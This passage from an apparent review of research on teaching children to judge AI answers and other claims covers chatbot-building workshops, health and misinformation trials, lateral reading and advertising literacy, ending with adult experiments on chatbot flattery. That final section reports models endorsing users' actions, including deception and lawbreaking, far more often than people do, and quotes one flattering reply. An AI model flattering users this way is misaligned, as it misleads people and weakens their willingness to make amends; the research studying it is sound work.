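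Practice is similarly limited, because pupils mostly get better at what they practise. The pupils in East Asia practised writing prompts and improved slightly at one part of it. The French pupils practised judging prompts and answers and asking again, and they changed in those skills. The American students got feedback on their facts but not on their links, and they improved much more on the facts. On this evidence, a lesson meant to improve checking should have pupils check real answers, some right and some wrong, and then find out how they did. The explanation can concentrate on the kinds of question where errors are likely. This is an inference from small studies with different tasks, so it is only a starting point for teachers.

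### Newer trials

A recent study from Romania reports far larger effects, but its sample sizes are inconsistent. Ignat (2026), in *Fostering Critical Thinking Toward AI-Generated Content in Middle School Students*, gave seventh-graders five weekly sessions on AI-generated content and disinformation. Their accuracy at telling AI-made texts and images from human-made ones rose from 51% to 69%, while a parallel class stayed close to chance. The paper says the two classes had 138 and 137 pupils, which would be extraordinarily large for school classes. However, its statistics fit two groups of 40, and the discussion mentions a sample of 80. The results deserve little weight until this discrepancy is explained. The study also tested a different skill, since a pupil who recognises that a chatbot wrote something still does not know whether it is true.

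A Chinese trial comes much closer to what is needed, although its students are older and it has no published results yet. Xiong (2026), in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, randomly assigned 24 classes with 480 vocational-college students to work with or without an AI system, and with or without a routine called TRACE, in four weekly sessions on career decisions. In TRACE, students define the decision, review the evidence and its uncertainty, assess alternatives, clarify their criteria, and then act and update. They received less prompting for each step from week to week, so that they would learn to go through the steps unaided.

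Afterwards, the students who had used AI all received the same ten pieces of AI advice. Some of the advice was sound. The rest contained a factual error, overlooked a constraint, clashed with the person's values or lacked enough information. Students passed an item only if they treated the advice appropriately, reached a suitable judgement and explained it adequately, so a class that had simply learned to distrust AI would fail the items with sound advice. Both of these groups had practised with AI but only one had the routine, so comparing them should show whether a structured way of deciding adds anything to ordinary experience.

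Xiong registered the trial only after collecting the data, so outsiders cannot confirm that the main outcomes were chosen beforehand. More students also dropped out of the group with AI alone, where 103 of 120 completed the test of AI advice, compared with 114 of 120 in the group with AI and the routine.

Other trials are larger but less directly about judging AI answers. In *Using Generative AI Well* (2026), researchers in Switzerland are randomly assigning schools to a brief training in generative AI. The trial runs until the end of 2028 and will assess pupils' apprenticeship applications and mock interviews, which could improve even if pupils get no better at spotting errors. *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era* is a planned trial of a 45-minute lesson on acting with purpose for about 3,000 Chinese pupils.

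A trial of a lesson on fraud may be the most useful model for an AI lesson. In *Calibrating Trust*, researchers in China are testing the 45-minute lesson with about 2,500 pupils aged roughly 12 to 14. Pupils learn the common signs of a scam, such as false authority and urgency, and how to decide whether a message is worth checking. They also learn the difference between healthy scepticism and excessive distrust, which the Estonian text left out.

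## Workshops in which children build or test AI systems

Some researchers teach children about AI by having them build it. The approach follows constructionism, Seymour Papert's theory that people learn especially well by making things they can test and improve. For example, a girl who wants a computer to tell unicorns from narwhals collects pictures, labels them, trains a model and tries it on a new drawing. If the model fails because she gave it too few pictures of narwhals, she sees for herself that a machine's answers depend on the examples somebody chose. She might then ask what a chatbot has learned from, and doubt it most on subjects where examples are scarce. That would be calibrated trust, but researchers who run these workshops have mostly measured what children say about AI before and after.

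### Training and programming machines

*How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change* (Druga and Ko, 2021) describes four weeks of after-school workshops in Massachusetts for 52 children aged 7 to 12. The children first played with Alexa and two small robots, Jibo and Cozmo. They then trained models to tell funny messages from serious ones and to recognise hands showing rock, paper or scissors, and built games that used these models. When a game misread a hand, they added pictures and retrained the model. They enjoyed trying to confuse their models, for instance with pictures of dogs in sunglasses.

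Some children's explanations became more accurate. One child had thought that computers, "once they were invented, knew stuff", and was surprised to learn that people teach them. Another realised that contradictory examples of faces would leave a robot "really mixed up". In general, children talked less about what the devices wanted and more about the people who had programmed them.

The changes in children's yes, maybe or no answers about the devices are less convincing. After the workshops, more children said that a device would not remember them, and fewer said that it was friendly. Druga and Ko tested five questions statistically, so they set a strict threshold, and only the change in answers about remembering passed it. Even that change may not be an improvement, since Jibo could learn to recognise faces. The question closest to trust was whether the devices told the truth. Druga and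 Ko saw no change in the answers to it, but it was not one of the five they tested.

Much younger children can follow how a machine learns. In *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, Park and Breazeal, 2019), 80 children aged four to six taught a LEGO robot called PopBots in three activities of 10 to 15 minutes each. In one, children sorted some foods into healthy and unhealthy, and the robot guessed where others belonged. The researchers then asked questions with right answers, which few such workshops do. One question was where the robot would put chocolate if it had learned only that strawberries and tomatoes are healthy. The correct answer is healthy, because the robot has no examples of unhealthy food.

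The median score was 70%, but a child who guessed would get about 45% on average, because seven of the ten questions had two possible answers and the other three had three. The children did not answer the questions before the activities, so some may have known the answers already.

Children who understood the robot better were more likely to see it as like a person. In the highest-scoring quarter, 73% said robots were more like people than toys, while 53% of the lowest-scoring quarter said they were more like toys. Williams and colleagues suggest that children who could imagine what the robot knew found the questions easier. If so, children may learn how a machine works partly by treating it as if it had a mind, and such lessons may not make it seem less human.

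Programming a voice assistant can also make pupils think more highly of it. *Alexa, Can I Program You?* (Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng, 2021) describes five online sessions that taught 47 American pupils aged 11 to 18 to build new functions for Alexa. On a seven-point scale, the pupils' average rating of Alexa's intelligence rose from 5.6 to 6.0, and their feeling of closeness to it rose from 3.0 to 3.5. Their rating of its trustworthiness did not change significantly. Pupils who found Alexa friendly also tended to find it trustworthy, although its friendliness does not show how often it is right.

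In a later workshop, described in *Learning Affects Trust*, Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues (2022) taught children and parents from eight countries to program an Alexa function that calculates carbon footprints, and asked them to explain any change in their trust. About a quarter of the written answers reported a change, and people most often said this was because they had learned where the assistant gets its information. This supports the constructionist idea that knowing where answers come from affects trust.

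The study does not show that trust changed in the right direction. Participants from Western and other rich, industrialised countries came to see Alexa as less competent. According to the paper, people who had never learned about AI came to believe more strongly that its information was correct. But their average score fell, and elsewhere in the paper a higher score means more belief, so it is unclear whether their belief rose or fell. Van Brummelen, Tian and colleagues left it to future research to define how much trust would be appropriate, so it is impossible to say whether either group improved.

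Training a small model also gives children only a partial idea of where a chatbot's answers come from. *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines* (2024) found that children designing their own trainable machines assumed the machines would already have abilities the children had not taught them. That assumption fits a chatbot, which its developers have trained on far more text than anyone could read. A child who trains a model on 20 drawings can look at all of them when it makes a mistake, but cannot trace a chatbot's error this way.

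### Showing children ChatGPT's mistakes

Children can also learn about a system's limits by studying its errors. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) worked with 26 American middle-school girls, only ten of whom had heard of ChatGPT. The girls saw screenshots of five real ChatGPT answers and marked each as correct, incorrect or unsure. Three of the answers were wrong: the product of two five-digit numbers, a list of research papers and instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. The girls marked these three answers as correct 59% of the time.

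The girls often relied on how an answer looked, and found it more convincing if it had numbered steps, dates or visible working. But the working also helped some of them catch the multiplication error. In one of the two groups, a few noticed something odd in the working and worked out the answer themselves, and others copied them. In that group 36% accepted ChatGPT's answer, compared with 67% in the other group, where few tried the multiplication. The answer, which the paper gives as 1147010, is about a thousand times too small. A rough estimate of 30,000 times 30,000, or 900 million, would have exposed the error.

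After the researchers revealed the right answers, the girls found it easier to name drawbacks of AI. One asked why anybody should trust ChatGPT with medical questions if it could not even multiply. Solyst and colleagues describe this as a shift from overtrust to disillusionment and a more realistic view.

The girl's caution about medicine is sensible because the stakes are high, but her reasoning is weaker, because an LLM of that period could be bad at long multiplication and good at common medical facts. The girls did not judge new answers after the discussion, so we can't tell whether they got better at spotting errors or only became more suspicious. In the experiment by Orticio and colleagues, younger children who had heard obvious falsehoods checked a later claim more, but the workshop did not test whether these girls would do the same.

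### Sliders for confidence and transparency

Ozturk and colleagues asked 115 learners aged 8 to 18 to design chatbots that other people could trust. The learners wrote a purpose, a personality and rules for each chatbot, and set four sliders to low, medium or high. The confidence slider controls whether the chatbot hedges its answers (low), suggests checking them (medium) or states them flatly (high). The transparency slider ranges from answers without any context to answers that include the chatbot's limits, sources and uncertainty. The other two sliders control how formal the chatbot is and how assertive it is when the user disagrees.

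Learners could test their chatbots, ask a second model to check an answer, and swap chatbots with classmates. The table shows the average final settings on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| | Grades 2–3 (44 chatbots) | Ages 10–13 (58 chatbots) | Ages 14–18 (17 chatbots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2.68 | 2.62 | 2.29 |
| Transparency | 2.18 | 2.28 | 2.59 |

The oldest group chose significantly less confidence and more transparency for their chatbots than either younger group. Some pupils aged 10 to 13 built joke chatbots that were supposed to sound sure of wrong answers, but these do not explain the difference in confidence, because it was larger among chatbots meant for schoolwork. In those, confidence was 2.69 for ages 10 to 13 and 2.13 for ages 14 to 18.

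Age may not explain the differences between the groups either, because their programmes also differed. The youngest children attended a three-week summer programme, the middle group a two-day camp, and the oldest an online course spread over six weeks. The 58 chatbots in the middle group came from only 24 pupils, but the analysis counts each chatbot separately, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Ozturk and colleagues call the age comparisons exploratory.

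A child who sets a chatbot's confidence to high does not necessarily believe every confident answer. The slider also applies one setting to all of the chatbot's answers, so a child cannot make it sound more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

One older pupil found that a chatbot set to high confidence and assertiveness was "stubborn" about its errors, while one with medium settings accepted corrections. The pupil described testing this only when the chatbot's answers were wrong. A sycophantic chatbot would accept a false correction just as readily, so the pupil also needed to dispute a right answer to check for sycophancy.

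### Built to be wrong

Pupils aged 10 to 13 made 34 chatbots for hobbies and fun, and designed ten of them to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil who had made both this kind of chatbot and a serious one called them "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do".

This makes sense from the maker's point of view, even though it sounds like a misunderstanding. Someone who knows that a chatbot is supposed to give wrong answers will not believe them, so the maker's trust may be well calibrated. A classmate who does not know the chatbot's purpose could easily be misled.

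The youngest children sometimes had a different idea of trust. Their class had made a chatbot based on a character from a shared story, and a teacher reported that one child could not trust him because he had eaten a whole picnic. That reason had nothing to do with whether the chatbot's answers were true. Children who answer "yes" to a questionnaire item about whether a chatbot is trustworthy may mean that it does its job or behaves well. Ozturk and colleagues suggest that chatbot-building tools should show separately how well a chatbot follows its design and how accurate its answers are.

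### Errors planted in secret

The tool also inserted errors into some of the chatbot's replies. Each time a learner sent a message, a separate model graded the chatbot's settings for clarity, specific rules and coherence. As long as any grade was low, the system rewrote the reply so that it was still fluent but factually wrong. Learners could not switch this off or see on the screen that it was happening.

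This guaranteed that learners who wrote vague instructions would see convincing errors, but it may have taught them the wrong cause. One pupil's chatbot "started hallucinating a lot", so the pupil added a rule to double-check information and said that this helped. The rule may have helped directly, or it may only have raised the grade and stopped the rewriting. Clear instructions can reduce some real errors, but they cannot supply a rare fact that the model never learned. A child who concludes that good instructions prevent hallucinations may trust a chatbot too much after writing a careful prompt. The pupils in Shanghai who blamed their own wording for ChatGPT's mistakes held a similar belief.

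Researchers could have used the planted errors to test directly whether learners distinguished the altered replies from the others, by comparing how often they questioned each kind. Ozturk and colleagues do not report these rates, but they suggest that future research examine when children accept, question or check replies.

They surveyed the two older groups instead. Both groups said that they understood AI and hallucinations better after the workshop, and felt much more able to build a trustworthy chatbot. But the survey recorded whether learners thought they could identify a made-up answer, not how many they caught. Learners may also have overestimated how well they could build a chatbot. When an AI grader rated replies from 61 of the chatbots, only 45% fitted the chatbot's stated purpose well enough to pass.

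Part of the same team also studied making chatbots as a way to teach children to detect hallucinations, in *When AI Gets It Wrong* (Tian, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026). Ozturk and colleagues cite that study when they say that children often lack ways to judge whether AI is reliable. They gave learners a fact-checking button for this reason.

Teachers can plant errors more openly. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes ToyTalk, a version of the tool in which the youngest children turn a toy into a talking character. Instructors could insert factual errors into some of the toy's answers, and in one lesson children checked its answers against what they had been reading. Because they had a reliable text, they could find an error even if they did not already know the fact.

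### Puzzles and monsters

Children can judge an AI system's answers more easily when they have solved the problem themselves. Dangol's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Designing Interactive AI Literacy Systems that Support Children's Critical and Reflective Engagement*, describes a game called AI Puzzlers, which 21 children aged 6 to 11 tried in two sessions. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the player must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Children solved a puzzle and then watched an AI system try it. They could compare its solution with its explanation and give it hints, such as "make a colored donut shape around the colors".

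The AI system's mistakes on easy puzzles surprised and amused the children. They began by spotting wrong answers, then started checking whether the system's explanation matched its solution. This habit is useful because a chatbot can describe a correct method and still give a wrong answer. But the children already knew the right solution and could see the errors at a glance. Children usually have neither advantage when they ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. The puzzles also came from a set that is usually easy for people and hard for AI systems, so the activity will produce fewer errors as models improve, unless teachers use older models.

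Another of Dangol's systems, CLIP4KIDS, lets children experiment with confidence cut-offs. Pupils in two fifth-grade classes in Seattle made monsters and designed a "smart lock" to let the monsters in. They chose how confident a model had to be that a picture showed a monster before the lock would open. A 90% cut-off kept out even pictures that closely matched the description, while a 5% cut-off let in far too much, so the children encountered the trade-off between undertrust and overtrust. Dangol used the activity to teach about bias and fairness, but a teacher could also use it to show why doubting every chatbot answer is not a solution.

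### What the children said and what they might do

None of the workshops that measured children's views before and after had a comparison group. In the first Alexa study, pupils may have felt closer to Alexa simply because they had spent a week with it. Children can also tell what the adults running a workshop hope to hear, so a girl who says that AI has drawbacks after being shown ChatGPT's mistakes may have changed her mind or may be repeating the lesson.

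The volunteers may not be typical either. The girls who worked with Solyst and colleagues had joined science and technology programmes at a university. In the two-day Alexa workshop, 99 pairs of children and parents expressed interest, but only 49 people completed at least one survey.

Children's own words are still good evidence of how they reason, which a larger trial might miss. A multiple-choice test would probably not have shown that some pupils call a chatbot trustworthy because it is reliably wrong, or that numbered steps make an answer look true. Teachers can address such ideas directly once they know about them. But they can't tell from a child's good explanation of one error whether that child will catch the next one, or accept the next right answer.

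The lessons may also carry over poorly to other systems. Williams and colleagues describe earlier research by Levy and Mioduser in which kindergarten children programmed a robot and then explained its behaviour in technical terms. When the same children described robots they had not programmed, they went back to explanations based on what the robots wanted. The same could happen with the chatbots children use for homework, which they have not programmed.

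## Large trials that taught children to judge claims and sources

Most studies of AI lessons have involved dozens or hundreds of pupils. Trials of lessons on judging health claims and news have involved thousands, and researchers have checked months later what pupils still knew. These trials did not ask pupils to judge a chatbot's answers, but the lessons taught a similar skill. One of the largest trials also checked whether pupils came to doubt true statements as well as false ones.

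### Treatment claims in Uganda

Informed Health Choices teaches children to judge claims about treatments, a term that covers anything people do to stay healthy or get better. In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020) tested it with a cluster-randomised trial, which assigned whole schools at random. They invited a random sample of 170 of 2,029 schools in central Uganda, and 120 agreed to take part. Half taught the lessons in 2016 and the other half carried on as usual.

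The lessons were for fifth-year pupils, mostly aged 10 to 12, and took one 80-minute double period a week for nine weeks. The textbook told a comic-strip story about two children, John and Julie, and taught twelve ideas. Some were about poor reasons for believing a claim, for example that a treatment is new or expensive, or that somebody got better after using it. Others were about fair comparisons, such as why the groups in a study need to be alike and why small studies can mislead. Teachers attended a two-day workshop beforehand and had a guide with lesson plans and extra examples.

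At the end of term, pupils took a test of 24 multiple-choice questions, two for each idea, and again a year later. They needed 13 right answers to pass and 20 to show mastery. A pupil who guessed every answer would have about a one in ten chance of passing.

| | Schools without the lessons | Schools with the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, end of term | 43% | 62% |
| Average score, a year later | 53% | 69% |
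| Passed, end of term | 27% | 69% |
| Passed, a year later | 52% | 80% |
| Showed mastery, end of term | 1% | 19% |
| Showed mastery, a year later | 5% | 29% |

Pupils who had the lessons did even better a year later than at the end of term. Pupils at the other schools caught up a little, so the difference in average scores, adjusted for the type of school, narrowed from 20 points to 17. Nsangi and colleagues considered several explanations, including practice from taking the same test before, but found none of them likely.

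Only 62% of the original pupils in the schools with lessons took the second test, compared with 45% in the other schools. The missing pupils could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers recalculated the effect as if all those missing from the comparison schools had been top scorers. The lessons would still have raised the average by about six points. That assumption is very pessimistic, and the true effect is probably much closer to 17 points.

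The test closely matched the lessons, which makes large gains easier to get. But it also had two questions on an idea the lessons left out: people may get better after a treatment without the treatment being the cause. A year later, 36% of pupils who had taken the lessons got both right, compared with 27% of those who had not. So there was modest transfer, meaning that pupils could use what they had learned on something new.

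Of the twelve ideas taught, the lessons helped least with conflicting interests, the idea that people who stand to benefit may make misleading claims. 47% of pupils who had the lessons got both questions on it right, compared with 37% of those who didn't. This idea is the most relevant to a chatbot that a company has set up to sell something.

A year later, the lessons had raised scores by 19 points among pupils with advanced reading skills but by only 11 points among those who lacked basic reading skills. Pupils who struggle to read may need a different version of such lessons, and they might also find it harder to check a chatbot's long written answers.

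### Did the children use it?

The differences were much smaller when researchers asked pupils about their own lives. A year after the lessons, 54% of pupils who had taken them said they had thought about the basis for the last treatment claim they heard, compared with 49% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Fewer of the pupils who had taken the lessons were very sure that the claim was true (20% compared with 25%), and more doubted it because the reason behind it was not good (28% compared with 19%).

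It is hard to say whether pupils doubted the right claims, because nobody knew which ones were true. Nsangi and colleagues checked whether pupils' confidence fitted the basis they reported for the claim, and pupils with lessons did about eight points better. However, pupils who distrusted everything would also have scored well, because they got a point for doubting the reason behind a claim whether it came from a personal story, an expert or a research study. Pupils who felt very sure got a point only if it came from a research study.

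The researchers also looked for harm. They asked teachers to record any unexpected problems in a journal, and neither the teachers nor the research assistants who watched the lessons reported any. The lessons took 12 hours, but exam results and attendance hardly differed between the two groups. The researchers had exam results from fewer than 100 of the 120 schools and attendance records from only 64.

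This is reassuring about lost time and upset children, but the trial did not test whether pupils had begun to reject treatments that work. The same project's Ugandan *Process Evaluation of Teaching Critical Thinking About Health*, which looks at a later version for secondary schools, points out that people can suffer unnecessarily when they don't believe reliable claims, as well as when they believe unreliable ones.

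That evaluation reports that the project's resources improve students' ability to appraise health claims and help teachers teach and assess critical thinking. Researchers have also run cluster-randomised trials of the secondary-school version, with one-year follow-ups, in Kenya (Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*) and Rwanda (Mugisha, Nyirazinyoye and colleagues, 2025, *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*).

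### True and false statements in Bihar

A trial in Bihar, India's poorest state, comes closer to measuring calibrated trust because it tested students on both true and false statements. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) recruited 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 from 583 villages. They randomly assigned villages to receive either four 90-minute classes on misinformation, spread over about 14 weeks, or four classes in conversational English, so both groups put in similar effort. But the researchers recruited different teachers for each course, so better teaching may account for some of the effect.

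The misinformation classes covered the harm false claims do, the biases of people and news media, ways of checking a claim, and how to talk to relatives who spread falsehoods. In one exercise, a student played a child whose parent repeats a false health claim at dinner, and had to work out how to respond. Students also had homework and took summary sheets home.

A few weeks after the last class, students rated eight health statements, four true and four false. Only two of the eight had come up in class. The false ones included claims that cow urine cures COVID-19 and that exorcism treats snake bites, which 55% of students in the comparison group believed. The classes improved students' ability to tell true from false by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about the 61st percentile. Belief in all four false statements fell.

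Belief in the true statements also fell slightly. Amar and colleagues consider this acceptable, because the students started out believing almost everything and even well-known Indian news channels sometimes broadcast false stories. The drop also did not clearly last. Four months after the classes, the researchers surveyed 2,059 of the students by phone. Students who had taken the classes were still more sceptical of false health statements, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their belief in true ones was only 0.06 standard deviations lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

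However, the true statements made this test of undertrust easy to pass. They were that smoking causes lung cancer, that handwashing prevents infections, that seat belts reduce injuries and that the COVID-19 vaccine works. Nearly all students already believed these statements, so becoming more cautious in general would barely change how many they accepted. For example, suppose a class accepts 95% of true statements and 55% of false ones. If it becomes cautious enough to accept only 40% of the false ones, with no change in how well it tells true from false (d′), it will still accept about 90% of the true ones.

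The political stories in the phone survey provide better evidence. The classes had avoided politics, and these stories had spread during the 2024 election, after the classes ended. Students who had taken the classes were again more sceptical of false stories, by 0.31 standard deviations, and believed the true ones just as much as the comparison group. Caution alone probably wouldn't produce this result, unless almost everybody believed the true political stories too. This is the strongest evidence from any of these trials that lessons can help students tell true claims from false ones, and that the improvement can carry over to another subject.

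Students' judgement of sources improved less. After four months, they distrusted unreliable sources more, by 0.14 standard deviations, but they also trusted reliable sources slightly less, by 0.07, a difference just short of statistical significance. A lesson that makes students doubt rumours may also make them doubt doctors and government health notices slightly more.

Students in the misinformation classes were no better than the comparison group at answering questions about bias in people and the media, although one session had covered that topic. They had evidently kept some useful habits but not the theory. By contrast, most students in the American AI lesson on hallucinations could explain false citations afterwards, but several still handed them in.

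The researchers offered students a choice between subscriptions to a serious newspaper and an entertainment magazine, and invited them to volunteer as "truth ambassadors" who would correct false rumours in their community. The classes had no overall effect on these choices. Boys became more willing to act against misinformation but girls did not, perhaps because it is harder for girls in Bihar to speak up in public.

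Parents seem to have learned from their children. In the phone survey, one parent or guardian of each student also rated health statements, and those whose children had taken the classes were 0.27 standard deviations better at telling true statements from false ones. They were more sceptical of the false statements and no less likely to believe the true ones. The homework and summary sheets may explain this.

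Amar and colleagues describe their study as the first randomised trial of a sustained media literacy course in classrooms. The Ugandan trial is arguably an earlier example, depending on whether lessons about treatment claims count as media literacy.

### Leaving the page

When professional fact checkers come across an unfamiliar website, they quickly leave it and search for what others say about whoever runs it. This is called lateral reading, and it is the central skill in Civic Online Reasoning, a curriculum developed at Stanford University. Education Week (2023) gives the example of ILSI, a research organisation with backing from the food industry. By opening a new tab and searching, readers can learn that the chocolate maker Mars left ILSI because it did not want to take part in "advocacy-led studies", and that Coca-Cola left in 2021. They would not find either fact on ILSI's own site.

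*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) tested lessons on this skill in an urban American school district. After training, high-school teachers taught six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory course on government. Students who had the lessons became significantly better at judging the credibility of online material. The abstract describes a matched comparison group, but the curriculum's own summary describes the analysis as cluster-randomised. It's therefore unclear how far classes were assigned at random, and the result deserves less weight than those from Uganda and Bihar.

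*Lateral reading* (2021), a paper about an online course for college students, lists several earlier studies in which middle-school, high-school and college students improved after in-person lessons in fact checkers' methods.

Lateral reading works even for pupils who know too little about a subject to spot an error. For example, a pupil can find out who funds a nutrition website without knowing anything about nutrition. Pupils can't rely on subject knowledge anyway, since even distinguished academics are fooled by websites outside their own field.

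### Knowing that an advert wants to persuade you

Advertising researchers have tested whether children are harder to persuade when they know that somebody wants to persuade them. Children can be taught this knowledge fairly easily. Givens (2020), in *Leveling Up to Literacy*, evaluated Admongo, an online game from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The game taught children to ask who is responsible for an advert, what it actually says and what the advertiser wants them to do. In a randomised experiment with 791 children aged 8 to 12, those who played the first part of the game scored about nine percentage points higher on a test of these ideas than those who had not. More children dropped out of the group assigned to play, so some of the difference may be due to which children stayed.

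The agency wanted Admongo to teach children to recognise advertising techniques and still pick out information that would help them choose what to buy, rather than to resist adverts. This is a sensible aim for lessons about chatbots too, but the experiment did not test how children responded to adverts afterwards.

Other research suggests that knowledge gives limited protection. *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022) reviewed experiments with participants aged 6 to 17. In the nine studies it combined, adverts for unhealthy products made young people like the brand or product more, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Seven studies examined whether participants who understood advertising better were less affected, and five found they were not.

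Packer and colleagues infer that media literacy lessons would not necessarily protect children. Their review can't show this directly, because it compared children who already differed in their understanding and left out experiments that tried to teach advertising literacy. A good lesson might teach more than the knowledge these studies measured, such as a habit of stopping to ask what an advert leaves out.

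Studies of actual lessons are not much more encouraging. *Effects of Media Literacy Intervention on Weight-Control Products Digital Marketing Targeting Adolescents* reports that students learned more about the marketing of these products and felt better able to resist it, but their intention to buy the products did not fall significantly. In *Advertising literacy training*, children still knew more about product placement a week after a training session, but the training affected what they asked for only if they did not much like adverts to begin with.

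A label may not help much either. *Testing the Effectiveness of a Disclosure in Activating Children's Advertising Literacy* found that telling children that a video blog contained advertising did not make them more critical of it or change how much they liked the brand. Children who said they felt more critical liked the brand less, but disliking the brand may have made them more critical.

A warning's effect may depend on what it says. Givens describes an experiment by Rozendaal and colleagues (2016) in which children wanted a product less if they had been told that an advert would try to manipulate them. Telling them only that the advert was commercial had no such effect. Perhaps children dislike being manipulated more than being sold something. The warning may also have put them off products they would have enjoyed. Researchers have tested similar warnings about AI mainly on adults.

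Adverts are a harder case than the rumours in Bihar because an advert can work without saying anything false. A child may know why a cartoon tiger is on the cereal box and still want the cereal. Similarly, a child may recognise flattery from a chatbot and still enjoy it. A lesson on spotting false answers therefore may not protect children from persuasion.

### Time, practice and trained teachers

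The three courses that improved children's judgement of claims or websites had a good deal in common.

| | Uganda | Bihar | Lateral reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons | Nine of 80 minutes | Four of 90 minutes | Six of 60 minutes |
| Total time | 12 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Spread over | A school term | About 14 weeks | Three months |
| Preparation for teachers | Two-day workshop | Two-day training | Professional development |
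| Practice | Exercises and class activities | Role play and homework | Leaving unfamiliar sites to search the web |

All of these trials took far longer than the four-minute text in Estonia or the two-hour workshop in France. An earlier Indian trial also suggests that length matters. Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, an experiment with 1,224 participants, tested an hour of face-to-face training during the 2019 election. Amar and colleagues report that the training had no effect. But it dealt with political misinformation and took place during an election, so its length was not the only difference.

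None of the trials assigned pupils to courses of different lengths, so they cannot show how many lessons are enough. In Bihar, the benefits appeared only among students who attended at least two classes, and for most measures at least three. But keener students probably attended more classes and might have done better anyway. Each class also reviewed earlier material, so the repetition may have mattered as much as the hours of teaching.

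Teachers needed to learn the material too. At the end of term in Uganda, 72% of teachers in schools with the lessons showed mastery on the pupils' test, compared with 15% in the other schools. If teachers are similarly unsure about how chatbots fail, a lesson plan alone won't be enough.

Support like this is affordable, at least in India. Amar and colleagues put the full cost of their course at $4.84 per student, or less than $1 if existing teachers taught it and one-off development costs were excluded. But they warn against assuming that it would work as well in ordinary schools. Their teachers were selected from 400 applicants, and the government issued a certificate to students who finished the course.

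### From rumours and websites to chatbots

These courses taught children questions they could ask of any claim, such as what it is based on and who is behind it. The questions are harder to use on a chatbot. A pupil who finds out who funds ILSI can use that to judge everything on its website, but one who finds out that OpenAI makes ChatGPT still does not know whether its answer about the Tudors is right. Lateral reading is still useful for any pages the chatbot links to, but to judge the answer itself, the pupil has to check the claim.

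Asking a chatbot what its claim is based on can also mislead pupils. A neighbour who recommends a herb may say only that it once seemed to help a cousin. A chatbot may cite a study that doesn't exist, so pupils would need to look for the evidence elsewhere.

Children who use chatbots lack some of the help that students in Bihar had, because their conversations are private. Fact-checking organisations had debunked every false health statement in the first test, because many people were spreading them. Nobody else sees a mistake in a reply to one child, so there may be no article correcting it, and a parent or classmate is less likely to hear it and object. Teachers could make up for some of this by having pupils bring chatbot answers to class and check them together.

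A chatbot also adapts its replies to the child, whereas a poster or television advert is the same for everyone, so a class can analyse it together. If a child raises a good objection, the chatbot may tailor a reply to it, and a sycophantic chatbot may just agree. Practice on fixed examples would not prepare pupils for this, because they would need to see how an answer changes when they give their own opinion first.

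The biggest difference may be that chatbots are often right. Suppose a better lesson led the hypothetical class described earlier to accept 40% of false statements instead of 60%, while their acceptance of true ones fell only from 90% to 87%. Their d′ would rise from 1.03 to 1.38, meaning they had become better at telling true statements from false ones. If half the statements they meet are false, as in the Bihar test, their share of correct decisions rises from 65% to about 74%. With a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, that share falls slightly, from 85% to 84%, because in every 100 answers they accept two fewer wrong ones but reject nearly three more right ones.

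Such a lesson would still be worthwhile if believing a wrong answer did at least a third more harm than rejecting a right one. The Ugandan lessons mostly gave children reasons to be sceptical, which suited a place with many unsupported claims about treatments. A course about chatbots would need to spend much more of its time on answers that sound doubtful but are true.

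## Experiments with adults on resisting flattery and persuasion by AI

Researchers have tested whether warnings and short lessons help people resist flattery and one-sided persuasion by chatbots. The main experiments recruited adults, so they can only suggest what would happen with children. Their results seem to conflict, since a warning about flattery had little effect but one about political persuasion worked rather well.

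### What flattery does

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. It used 3,027 general requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For all 2,000 posts, Reddit users had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

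The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. People endorsed 39% of the actions in the general requests, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. People endorsed none of the actions in the Reddit posts, and the models' rate was 51 points higher. The zero results from how the researchers chose the posts, so a model could match it only by agreeing with Reddit users every time. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a third set, such as deceiving people and breaking the law.

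Such flattery can be hard to recognise. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of a user who had pretended to their girlfriend that they were unemployed for two years. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be sycophantic or not. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after sycophantic replies, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

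| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far in the right they felt | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the same chatbot again. They thought the sycophantic and disapproving chatbots were equally objective, according to Stanford University.

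The experiments had no neutral replies, because people often read those as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies making people feel guilty. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people who felt they were in the right may have been correct.

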